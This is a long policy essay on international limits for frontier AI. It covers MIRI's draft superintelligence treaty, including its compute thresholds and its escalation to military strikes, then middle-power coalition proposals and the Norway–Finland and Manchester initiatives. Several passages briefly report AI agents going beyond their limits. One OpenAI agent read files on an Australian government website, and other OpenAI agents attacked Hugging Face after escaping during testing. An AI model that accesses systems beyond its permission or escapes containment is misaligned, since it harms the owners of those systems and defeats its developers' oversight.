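The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, argued before the September meeting that only the United States and China could create effective global limits, and urged them to contain AI systems that improve themselves. Doing so would weaken the charge that safety is a cover for American power, because the United States would be restraining itself in return for Chinese restraint. Other countries would also be safer if the limits worked. Kenya, for example, would have little reason to object that nobody had consulted it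 before OpenAI and Moonshot agreed to stop doing something dangerous, although Kenyans might have to wait longer for better models.

The complaint becomes much stronger if the United States and China also agree to stop others from catching up. They would keep their models and most of the world's chips, while India would face limits it had no part in setting and could no longer turn to one power for help against the other. Such a deal would prevent some dangerous projects, but it would also make it harder for countries to escape the division of the world that the diffusion framework attempted.

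Even the incident hotline between Washington and Beijing would exclude other countries. When an OpenAI agent read files on an Australian government website in June, Australia was the country that most needed a warning, and the hotline would not have provided one. The two governments could fix this by promising to tell any country whose systems an agent has entered, without giving other countries a vote on their AI programmes.

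## Treaties that would bind countries outside them

A deal in which the United States and China stop everyone else from catching up already exists on paper. In November 2025 the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty under which the two countries would halt progress towards superintelligence and prevent it everywhere else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country, including those that refuse to join. (Other campaigners want a coalition that could begin without either superpower.)

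### Two governments in charge

Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. Both must agree before the council takes any new decision, and either can veto the technical body that would run the system day to day. The council may admit other countries but does not have to. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the whole agreement for every party as soon as its own members agree. Other parties may send it recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

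Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who has power over AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Both points are fair, but a country that joined in the first year might be bound by different rules in the second without having agreed to the change.

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. For a run between the two limits, American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve it in writing, so a Brazilian university could train a medium-sized model in São Paulo only if the United States and China both allowed it. Further training of models that already existed when the agreement began is capped at a lower level, 10^23 FLOP.

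Article V gives parties 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into registered facilities open to inspection. Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips to non-parties. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and forbids parties to fund, teach or publish the most dangerous of this research. Work on narrower uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

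A party may withdraw under Article XV, but it must give twelve months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft defines advanced chips broadly enough to include phone processors, so South Korea could leave only by giving up much of its chip industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A country that has left remains subject to the "protective actions" in Article XII, which include military force.

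### A thousand chips for a month

An H100 can in theory perform almost 10^15 operations per second in a common number format. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable assumption. A thousand H100s would perform 4 x 10^17 operations per second and reach 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | 10^23 FLOP (limit for further training of older models) | 10^24 FLOP (ban on new models) |
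|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 chips | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 chips would reach the ban's threshold in only 11.7 days. Their figure is lower because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform faster, and slightly less time waiting. At the price they give, the chips would cost about $31 million, which is a lot for a university but well within most governments' budgets.

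The limit is low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 x 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which anyone could download when MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

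A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would almost certainly be weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that Moonshot released in November. The owner of 1,000 chips could do something more dangerous by downloading Kimi and training it further, which would break the 10^23 limit in three days. The draft therefore restricts further training of existing models more tightly than the training of new ones, but it can't remove the copies of Kimi that people already have.

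### From a question to an air strike

A hypothetical country of 40 million people has stayed out of the agreement because its parliament would not accept foreign control of its data centres. It bought 1,000 H100s before the agreement began. It now wants to train a model in its own languages for schools and clinics, using slightly more than 10^24 FLOP.

The coalition would first have to find the cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. Sales records and informants would help more than satellites. Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers. An engineer might, for example, report the project a week after training starts.

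Under Article II, paragraph 2(a), unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so the coalition would not need to show that anyone was trying to build it. A party could have applied for an exemption under Article IV, which allows them for medical technology and other safe uses. The council may ask a country outside the treaty for information, but that country would have no right to a hearing, because only parties can use the dispute procedure in Article XI.

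Article XII lists steps that should normally come before force: trade restrictions or sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In a later post defending partial adoption, MIRI's team adds import bans on AI services and restrictions on raw materials. The team also wants researchers who do forbidden work to risk arrest even if they move to a country that hasn't joined the treaty.

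These measures work slowly, if at all. The Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since 2006 without ending its nuclear programme, and this training run has three weeks left. Article XII lets parties skip the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and almost any run on a cluster of this size would qualify. The coalition could therefore reach what the draft calls a last resort within the month.

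A party to the treaty might first sabotage the cluster with a cyberattack or seize its chips. If that failed, Article XII, paragraph 3 would allow "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The attacker would have to limit itself to necessary and proportionate action, publish its reasons and targets, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not occupy territory permanently or use the strike to change the government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

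The council would review the strike afterwards, but its decisions require agreement among its members. If American aircraft had carried out the attack, the United States could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might pay chip owners at home for handing over their hardware, but they propose no payment to a country whose data centre a party destroys by mistake.

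MIRI can reply that these provisions are meant to prevent wars. Its *Summary* argues that states that understood the danger might attack a rival's project with or without a treaty, and that the agreement gives them alternatives such as inspections. This is an advantage, because published limits on force are better than none. The imagined country could also escape at any stage by stopping the run. But Article XII would restrain governments that already want to attack, and those governments would also know in advance that dozens of other countries will accept the attack as legitimate.

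### Yudkowsky and the airstrike sentence

The dispute over force began with an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in TIME on 29 March 2023. He argued that FLI's proposed six-month pause was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to accept some risk of nuclear war.

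VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported this as a proposal to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky denied it two days after the essay appeared. He said he meant a conventional strike, which governments should be willing to carry out even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He also conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and called a threat to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He thought a plan that required every country to join voluntarily would be impossible.

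Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying known rules, from violence by individuals, which he rejects as both wrong and useless. He argues that speaking plainly about air strikes makes them less likely, because wars often start when one government misjudges what another will fight over. If North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he says the United States and China should tell North Korea sincerely that they are terrified and will destroy the building unless it stops.

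Clear warnings would probably prevent some wars, but the MIRI draft makes force less predictable than Yudkowsky's principle requires. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days without the council's approval. A non-party might start a run below the limit and be above it a week later.

The threat of force would also affect countries very unequally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states could strike each other's data centres, but that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Although Article XII formally applies to them, the coalition would be far more willing to bomb the imagined country, which has no nuclear weapons, than to attack Virginia or Guizhou.

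### What the law allows

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 34), and a non-party takes on an obligation only by expressly accepting it in writing (Article 35). So the draft could not make the imagined country's training run illegal, although Article XII refers to non-parties as if they could violate its limits.

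A country that stays out of a treaty still has some legal duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that existing law, including human rights law, already requires states to take precautions against the dangers of AI and to cooperate with one another. The ruling against Albania over the mines in its waters supports the same conclusion. These duties could help someone bring a case before a court or a human rights body, but they do not entitle another country to enforce them with missile strikes.

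The coalition's milder measures are mostly lawful. A country may generally refuse to sell chips to another, as the United States already does. The International Court of Justice did not treat the American embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. Sabotaging or seizing equipment on another state's territory is much harder to justify.

The UN Charter forbids military force except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Parties to the MIRI draft would promise not to regard a strike that follows its terms as aggression, but they can't give up a non-party's rights on its behalf, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A country that joined would at least have accepted the risk of a strike on its own territory, though lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent to that in advance.

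Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, and adds that the speed and scale of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", but many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. Under the traditional test, which comes from the British destruction of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

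The best argument that a training run can meet this test is that imminence should depend on the last chance to prevent the harm. A country can usually wait until enemy forces are moving, because it can still defend itself then. If superintelligence would defeat every defence soon after it existed, the last chance would come before training finished. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related strategic argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wanted to stop it by force would have to strike before it was complete. The lack of a hostile plan would not matter much, since an AI that escaped its developers' control could kill people the developers never meant to harm.

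On the other side, a country trains a model on its own territory, and training by itself injures nobody. In the Nicaragua case the court held that even arming rebels in another country was not an armed attack. Yudkowsky cites Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent, but the Security Council unanimously condemned that strike as a clear violation of the Charter. A breach of the training limit would also give the coalition very little evidence that an attack was coming, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous.

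The argument would also permit attacks that MIRI would presumably not want. Katzke and Futerman argue that China and Russia could rationally see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres and chip factories. If a training run of 10^24 FLOP counted as an imminent attack, China could already claim a right to bomb American companies' data centres, since those companies exceed that threshold by a wide margin and several openly aim to build superintelligence.

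A run like the imagined country's is therefore not an imminent armed attack on any reasonable reading. A project might qualify as one if reliable tests showed that it was weeks away from a system that nobody could control. Some lawyers would still disagree, but few governments would wait for their agreement before acting. The weakness of the draft is that paragraph 2(a) of Article II lets the coalition treat a run like the imagined country's as if it were such a project.

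Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has called the agreement a "defensive military coalition" and compared it with earlier alliances between former enemies. Unlike an ordinary defensive alliance, which responds to an attack on a member, this one could respond to a project in a country that had attacked nobody.

The other precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are of mixed value. The UN sanctions on North Korea show that a country can leave a treaty and still face lawful pressure, because they came from the Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members. The cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025 had no such authority. Iraq and Iran had both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the states that attacked them could at least accuse them of breaking their own promises. Scher and colleagues cite these cases to show that such measures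 are feasible, not that they are lawful.

The Security Council offers a better legal route because countries accept its authority when they join the UN. It can impose duties on every member, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The United States and China are permanent members, so if both wanted a worldwide limit on AI training, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps before force, but does not require its approval. Scher and colleagues could object that if approval were required, a Russian veto might doom everyone. That is a serious objection if their estimate of the danger is right, but a coalition that acts without the Council's approval should admit that it is breaking the law to prevent a catastrophe.

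### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep such weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire them. In exchange, the treaty promises those other members access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. It now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

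MIRI's draft is more equal in one respect, because its ban on large training runs would apply to the United States and China from the start. Both countries have far more to give up than Kenya does, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would sacrifice the American lead.

But the two leading countries would keep the models they had already built. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and there are more now. Their owners could continue to run them and sell access. A country without such a model could not train its own during the halt, which Scher and colleagues think might last decades.

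The draft also gives smaller countries less control over the rules than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Its council is modelled on what Scher and colleagues call the treaty's Board of Governors, which is in fact the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. That board has 35 members from all regions. The two members of MIRI's council could amend the draft for everyone, whereas an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, without having to dismantle its power stations first.

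MIRI's draft also has no equivalent of the five nuclear powers' promise to disarm. Many countries without nuclear weapons complain that those powers have not kept it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as a strong record of solving the problem of aligning AI with human values, but leave the details open. They don't commit the United States and China to share control with others by any date, so other countries would have no such promise to invoke.

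### What non-parties would get in return

MIRI's team has three main replies to the objection that some countries will stay outside the treaty. Wealthier parties would help pay for monitoring and give poorer ones technical assistance. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing for socially beneficial purposes. The team also argues that no country can treat superintelligence as a purely domestic matter, because a system built in any country could kill people worldwide.

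Sharing costs would make joining easier and matters most to small countries with no intelligence agencies able to track chips. Article III already makes the council's members pay the regular budget. But the treaty creates most of these costs, so covering them for a poor country leaves it only about as well off as it was before the treaty.

Supervised computing is worth more. A member could buy chips with a presumption of approval and use them to run existing models in its hospitals and schools, and a country with no chips might gain a service it couldn't otherwise afford. But a country that could already buy chips would mainly be getting back, under supervision, what the coalition had taken away. The draft doesn't specify how much computing any country would receive. A binding minimum share for poorer members would bring this much closer to real compensation.

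A country that stays outside the treaty gets neither benefit automatically. The draft would let non-parties rent supervised chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues at MIRI say the coalition could end that too. They want countries that stay outside to be at a disadvantage, and describe building superintelligence alone as "a visible, difficult, losing bet". That is sensible if the purpose is to get countries to join, but it makes their agreement mean less.

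Under international law, a government that joins a treaty to avoid sanctions or to obtain chips has usually given valid consent, even if it had little choice. But under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained through a threat of force that violates the UN Charter. Since the draft puts sanctions and air strikes on the same scale of escalation, a new member might later argue that it had joined under an unlawful threat. MIRI could reduce this problem by stating that no country will face force merely for refusing to join, which already seems to be its intention.

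The strongest of the three replies is that extinction crosses borders, but this is a reason for acting without a country's consent, and it includes no compensation. Yudkowsky would mostly leave products that harm only their users to the buyer and seller, but he thinks products that kill people on the other side of the planet call for treaties. Few people would object to this principle. If a project really were about to kill everyone, its host country could hardly complain that others stopped it without permission, and the country's own citizens would be among those saved.

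For most non-parties, that protection would be the largest benefit of the agreement, and they would give up little for it because they have no frontier projects. Its value depends on how great the danger is, which only the council would assess. The imagined country would lose its data centre, and perhaps some of the people working there, because two other governments had decided that 29 days of training on 1,000 chips was too great a risk. It would not have consented or been compensated. An independent inspection before any strike, with a right for the country to prove that its model was harmless, would delay the coalition by a few days and might have shown that the model was for schools and clinics.

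## What middle powers should do: restrain the superpowers or look after themselves

MIRI's draft treaty could not take effect until both the United States and China had agreed to it, and neither seems close. Other governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. ControlAI wants middle powers such as Britain, Japan and India to act together to make the superpowers stop developing superintelligence. Other writers who take superintelligence just as seriously think middle powers can't do this, and would rather they prepare for AI they can't control or bargain with Washington for access to it.

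### A coalition without Washington or Beijing

ControlAI developed its plan with Conjecture, an AI company in London. The plan rests on a forecast by the same team. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow until it could overpower everyone else. The race would then end with one superpower dominating the world, people losing control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacking the leader and starting a major war.

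A middle power might ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy known in the forecast as the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war in the meantime. Even then, the ally would have no defence if the superpower later ignored its sovereignty.

This is convincing if a small lead keeps growing. So far it has not, since the best Chinese open models have stayed within months of the American ones, but AI has only recently begun to do much of the research. Some allies are doing quite well for now. The United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence and offered the Americans capital and energy in return for advanced models and a part in Stargate, a huge American data-centre programme. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state".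 But the American order of June 2026 cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models, including those in partner countries.

Members of the coalition would accept inspection rules like those in MIRI's draft, stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If a non-member continued dangerous research, all members would impose the same penalties at the same time, which would spread any retaliation among them. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation, and members would publish these steps in advance so that outsiders knew what would trigger each one. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, though existing law barely supports that claim.

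The paper expresses the hope that a growing coalition would eventually turn the superpowers against each other. If either China or the United States joined, it could help isolate the other, so each would have a reason to join first.

MIRI argues that a partial coalition can work if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, but middle powers control only part of this. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and South Korea makes much of the memory, but American companies design most AI chips and own most of the large clouds. Cutting off supplies would probably delay the superpowers for some years, until they had built their own supply chains. That delay is worth having if catastrophe is close. But the plan acknowledges that a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach might accept isolation for a chance of total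 victory. The coalition would then have to rely on military threats against nuclear powers, which few governments would believe.

### The 20 per cent rule

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. The obvious founders are the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, which are rich and used to working together. These rounded shares use 2025 estimates, with GDP at market exchange rates:

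| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The six founders | 30% | 9% |
| The founders and India | 34% | 27% |
| The founders, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% |

The founders have enough money but fewer than half the people they need. India alone would make up the difference. Without India, they would need at least four other very populous countries. The agreement therefore couldn't begin without some governments in the Global South, and those governments could insist on changes first, a power they lack at most AI summits.

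It is less clear why India would join the coalition. Its software companies sell heavily to American customers and would be an easy target for retaliation. Indian businesses would also have to give up American AI services while the United States stayed outside. In November 2025, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*, the Indian prime minister called for a global compact based on human oversight, safety and transparency. The coalition could offer him that, but he also wanted technology to be open source. A coalition that treats dangerous AI as contraband could hardly let companies publish the most capable models.

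Latin American governments also worry about ending up in low-value roles, such as hosting data centres for others, a risk that Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns middle-income countries face. The plan does little about this, because it relies mainly on penalising countries that stay outside the coalition. Penalties can't persuade the first members to join, since no coalition exists yet to impose them. The founders would have to offer something, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or computing power.

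Washington could also tempt members away one at a time with better trade terms. One of the people who wrote the plan has conceded this and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would also give India another reason not to join.

### Leicht's case against pressing the superpowers

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay of January 2026, praises the ControlAI plan for honesty. He says it shows what restraining the superpowers would really take, and that no group of governments with such different politics would agree to it. His argument goes further than this one plan:

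1. Pressure from abroad no longer changes what American developers do.
2. Attempts at such pressure discredit AI safety in the United States.
3. They also ask middle powers to spend scarce leverage on the world's behalf instead of their own.
4. So advocates in those countries should work on resilience and national strategy.

Leicht's main evidence for the first premise is the EU's AI Act, which the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. He thinks the part about dangerous models is fairly well designed, but says that a developer who finds it burdensome can ask the American government to intervene. He also argues that using a market to regulate foreign companies works best when nobody important is paying attention, because officials can agree on technical rules and companies can get used to them before politicians start to object. In his view, AI is now far too prominent for this. C. Raja Mohan's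 *Middle Powers Can't Shape the Global Order* (Foreign Policy, 2026) is more broadly sceptical, arguing that cooperation makes middle powers less exposed to the superpowers but gives them little influence over an order that the United States and China dominate.

Britain is a partial exception, because its AI Security Institute helped make Anthropic's Fable safer through expertise rather than pressure. But that influence depends on American permission, which can be withdrawn. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that in October the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving the institute early access to models.

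On the second premise, Leicht says American advocates often have to deny that they want to import European regulation. He warns that one or two media campaigns could do real damage if Americans came to believe that foreigners were trying to regulate the US economy without asking them. The mistaken reports in September about ControlAI and the Sanders bill were a small example of this.

The damage seems limited so far. Polls show strong American support for safety rules. The employees of frontier companies who appealed to Washington in July argued that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The White House has set up voluntary reviews of new models before release, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. President Trump attacks global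 AI rules as "globalist", but he is hostile to international bodies in general, and quieter advocates probably would not have changed his mind.

The third premise is partly right. Leicht complains that safety advocates hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the race. A government could reasonably feel that such advisers were working for someone else. But preventing a catastrophe that would kill a country's own citizens is also in its national interest. Leicht notes that some advocates argue this, but says that nobody had made much progress in winning support for it. That was fair in January, but by September more than 20 leaders had signed a call for international control of frontier AI, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a national reason for doing so. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations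 in call for control* quotes him as saying that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation".

### What resilience can and can't do

Leicht's reasons for his alternative should be hard for safety advocates to dismiss. Criminals may attack middle powers first, because their people are rich and their governments have paid less attention to AI. If American AI replaces large numbers of workers, the US government can tax the companies and help the unemployed, but the Canadian or South Korean government may have little to tax. Countries that suddenly gain or lose military strength may start wars. Advocates could help governments fund cyber defences, plan for lost jobs and decide what AI to buy. Leicht also thinks stronger middle powers might one day influence the superpowers again.

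The first of these worries has already come true. In November 2026, an attack disabled some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the government believes the attackers used AI, and it received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Better defences would help against such attacks whoever leads in AI. The economic case is also good, since most factories and hospitals don't need the best model. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the best are enough for most uses, and that Britain and Canada should compete on using AI well.

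But if people lost control of a superintelligence, better cybersecurity in Canada would not protect Canadians. For anyone who thinks such a loss of control is likely, even a small chance of influencing the superpowers could be worth more than a large improvement in resilience. Leicht's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first premise, that the chance of influencing them is close to zero.

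Advocates may not have to choose so sharply. Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, replied to Leicht on the Effective Altruism Forum that Nigerian officials tend to treat extinction as someone else's problem but respond at once to the fear that their workers and data will enrich San Francisco. Oladimeji still rejects the idea that national interest and global safety are separate strategies, because an official who understands how AI systems fail can both protect Nigerians and contribute more to international negotiations. This argument works for training and testing, which serve both purposes, but it doesn't settle what to do when the purposes conflict, for example when a trade sanction would make the world safer and Nigeria poorer.

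### Trading help against China for access

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, starts from the same forecast as ControlAI but reaches a conclusion close to the Vassal's Wager. It predicts that American companies will build superintelligence, which could leave allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea powerless. But it argues that the United States isn't certain to beat China and needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support. It recommends that the allies help, and demand in return that their companies and armed forces get frontier AI on nearly the same terms as American ones.

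Unlike in the Vassal's Wager, the allies would keep a way out. If Washington refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The allies could also build data centres for American companies, invest in them and become customers too valuable to lose. Much later, they might demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

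If this failed to keep them strong, the allies would ask the United States to design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought acknowledges that the promise would bind only if Americans could never retrain or replace the AI, which would mean giving it military and political power permanently. Verifying the promise would require working out who would win a war between the AI and its owners.

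The proposal has a weakness long before that point, because goodwill did not get Britain an exemption from the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Forethought would answer that this is why allies need an alternative. A partial one already exists, because anyone can download a Chinese open model. A country could use one without selling China any machines, but the quality of this alternative depends on what Chinese companies decide to release next.

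The bargain also has serious drawbacks for anyone worried about safety, because allies that help Washington beat China are helping it to race, and a threat to arm China would speed up the other side. Forethought concedes that more centres of power could bring more wars and more competition, but argues that they would avoid staking everything on American democracy. The bargain is open only to countries that make something China needs.

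Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a less drastic course, in which middle powers build enough capacity of their own that they can still choose between American and Chinese suppliers without breaking with either. That would reduce the harm from the next cut-off, but it wouldn't make either superpower's AI safer.

### Safety tests as the price of a market

In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a way to press developers without isolating their countries. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their article for Project Syndicate. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would agree on common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. A developer that didn't meet them could not sell in any of these markets. The governments would also share testing facilities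 and incident reports, and agree on red lines in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

This is the Brussels effect with more countries behind it, so Leicht's objection about American retaliation applies, but less strongly than it did against the AI Act alone. Washington would have to punish many important trading partners at once, and developers have less reason to ask it to. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would take voluntary safety measures, so they might not think a rule enforcing similar promises was worth a trade war.

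The threat to shut out a developer is harder to believe. Governments were furious when they lost Anthropic's models in June. If a leading model failed the tests, they would have to impose the same loss on their own hospitals and companies, possibly for much longer. Fines and delays would be easier to start with than a complete ban.

Market rules also take effect too late to prevent some dangers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before the models were on sale. The common requirements could also cover how developers contain models in the laboratory. In October, some 400 scientists from 34 countries asked that developers keep advanced models off external networks at first, under independent supervision. Foreign inspectors would need access to American laboratories to check this, and the US government could refuse to let them in.

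### The leaders' call for an agency

Middle powers had begun to act together before LaForge and Orr wrote. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney of Canada to ask for support. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their joint text on 21 September.

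The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory tests before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution to set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

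The first signatories were 20 countries and the European Commission, and signing the text required almost nothing of them. They included Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and Kazakhstan, so support extended beyond the West, but not India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Britain or France. The UAE also signed, which shows that a close American partner in AI can call for international control. The 20 countries have about 6 per cent of the world's people and 15 per cent of its GDP. Even if the Commission's signature counted for the whole EU, the signatories would have fewer than half the people that ControlAI's coalition needs.

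Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call binds nobody, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions. The day after the call appeared, Trump rejected any global scheme of control, as one would expect from Leicht's first premise.

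The initiative continued. In late October, leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting, after which experts were to study safety measures and possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. They could start with incident reporting. Australia and Canada, for example, could warn each other about a rogue AI agent without a new UN agency or American consent.

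### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham did not sign, although Norway and Canada are among Britain's closest friends. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who thought Burnham should have signed, explained the reluctance partly by Britain's special access to American models through its AI Security Institute, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If Jones is right, Britain shows the drawback of a bargain like Forethought's, in which access to American AI gives a country knowledge and some influence but also a reason not to annoy Washington. That same week Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

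Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" instead. On 30 November he proposed a Manchester Compact on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 will agree when its leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Under its principles of human control and openness, people would be able to intervene when AI went wrong, and developers would report incidents quickly. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. 10 Downing Street also says Britain will open the institute's expertise to other countries.

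That offer may matter more than the compact. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If it trained testers in Brazil or Kenya, those countries could check the models they buy and take a fuller part in negotiations. This would suit both Leicht, who wants stronger middle powers, and advocates who want global standards.

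The G20 also includes the countries that the Norwegian and Finnish call lacked. Without the United States and China, its member countries and the EU have about 44 per cent of world GDP and 39 per cent of world population, so they could easily pass ControlAI's entry test. But the G20 works by consensus, and its AI texts have never been binding. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI never use the language of competition or rivalry. Turobov takes this as proof that cooperation can survive bad relations between governments. It may equally show that governments find it easy to agree on non-binding texts.

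The compact could go ahead despite American opposition. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in 2025 and refused to join its declaration, but the others adopted it anyway, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes. A Manchester Compact without the United States would not bind the government that hosts most frontier developers. It could still affect those developers if the other members required them to meet its standards before selling in their markets, as LaForge and Orr suggest. Burnham has not proposed this, though British officials have threatened AI companies with legislation if they don't give the government full visibility of new models.

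The timetable is the other problem. The AI Security Institute's letter, which prompted Burnham's warning, said that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until November 2027. Britain and Norway don't have to wait either, because they agreed on 12 November to share methods of testing advanced AI and look for ways to bring their two initiatives together.
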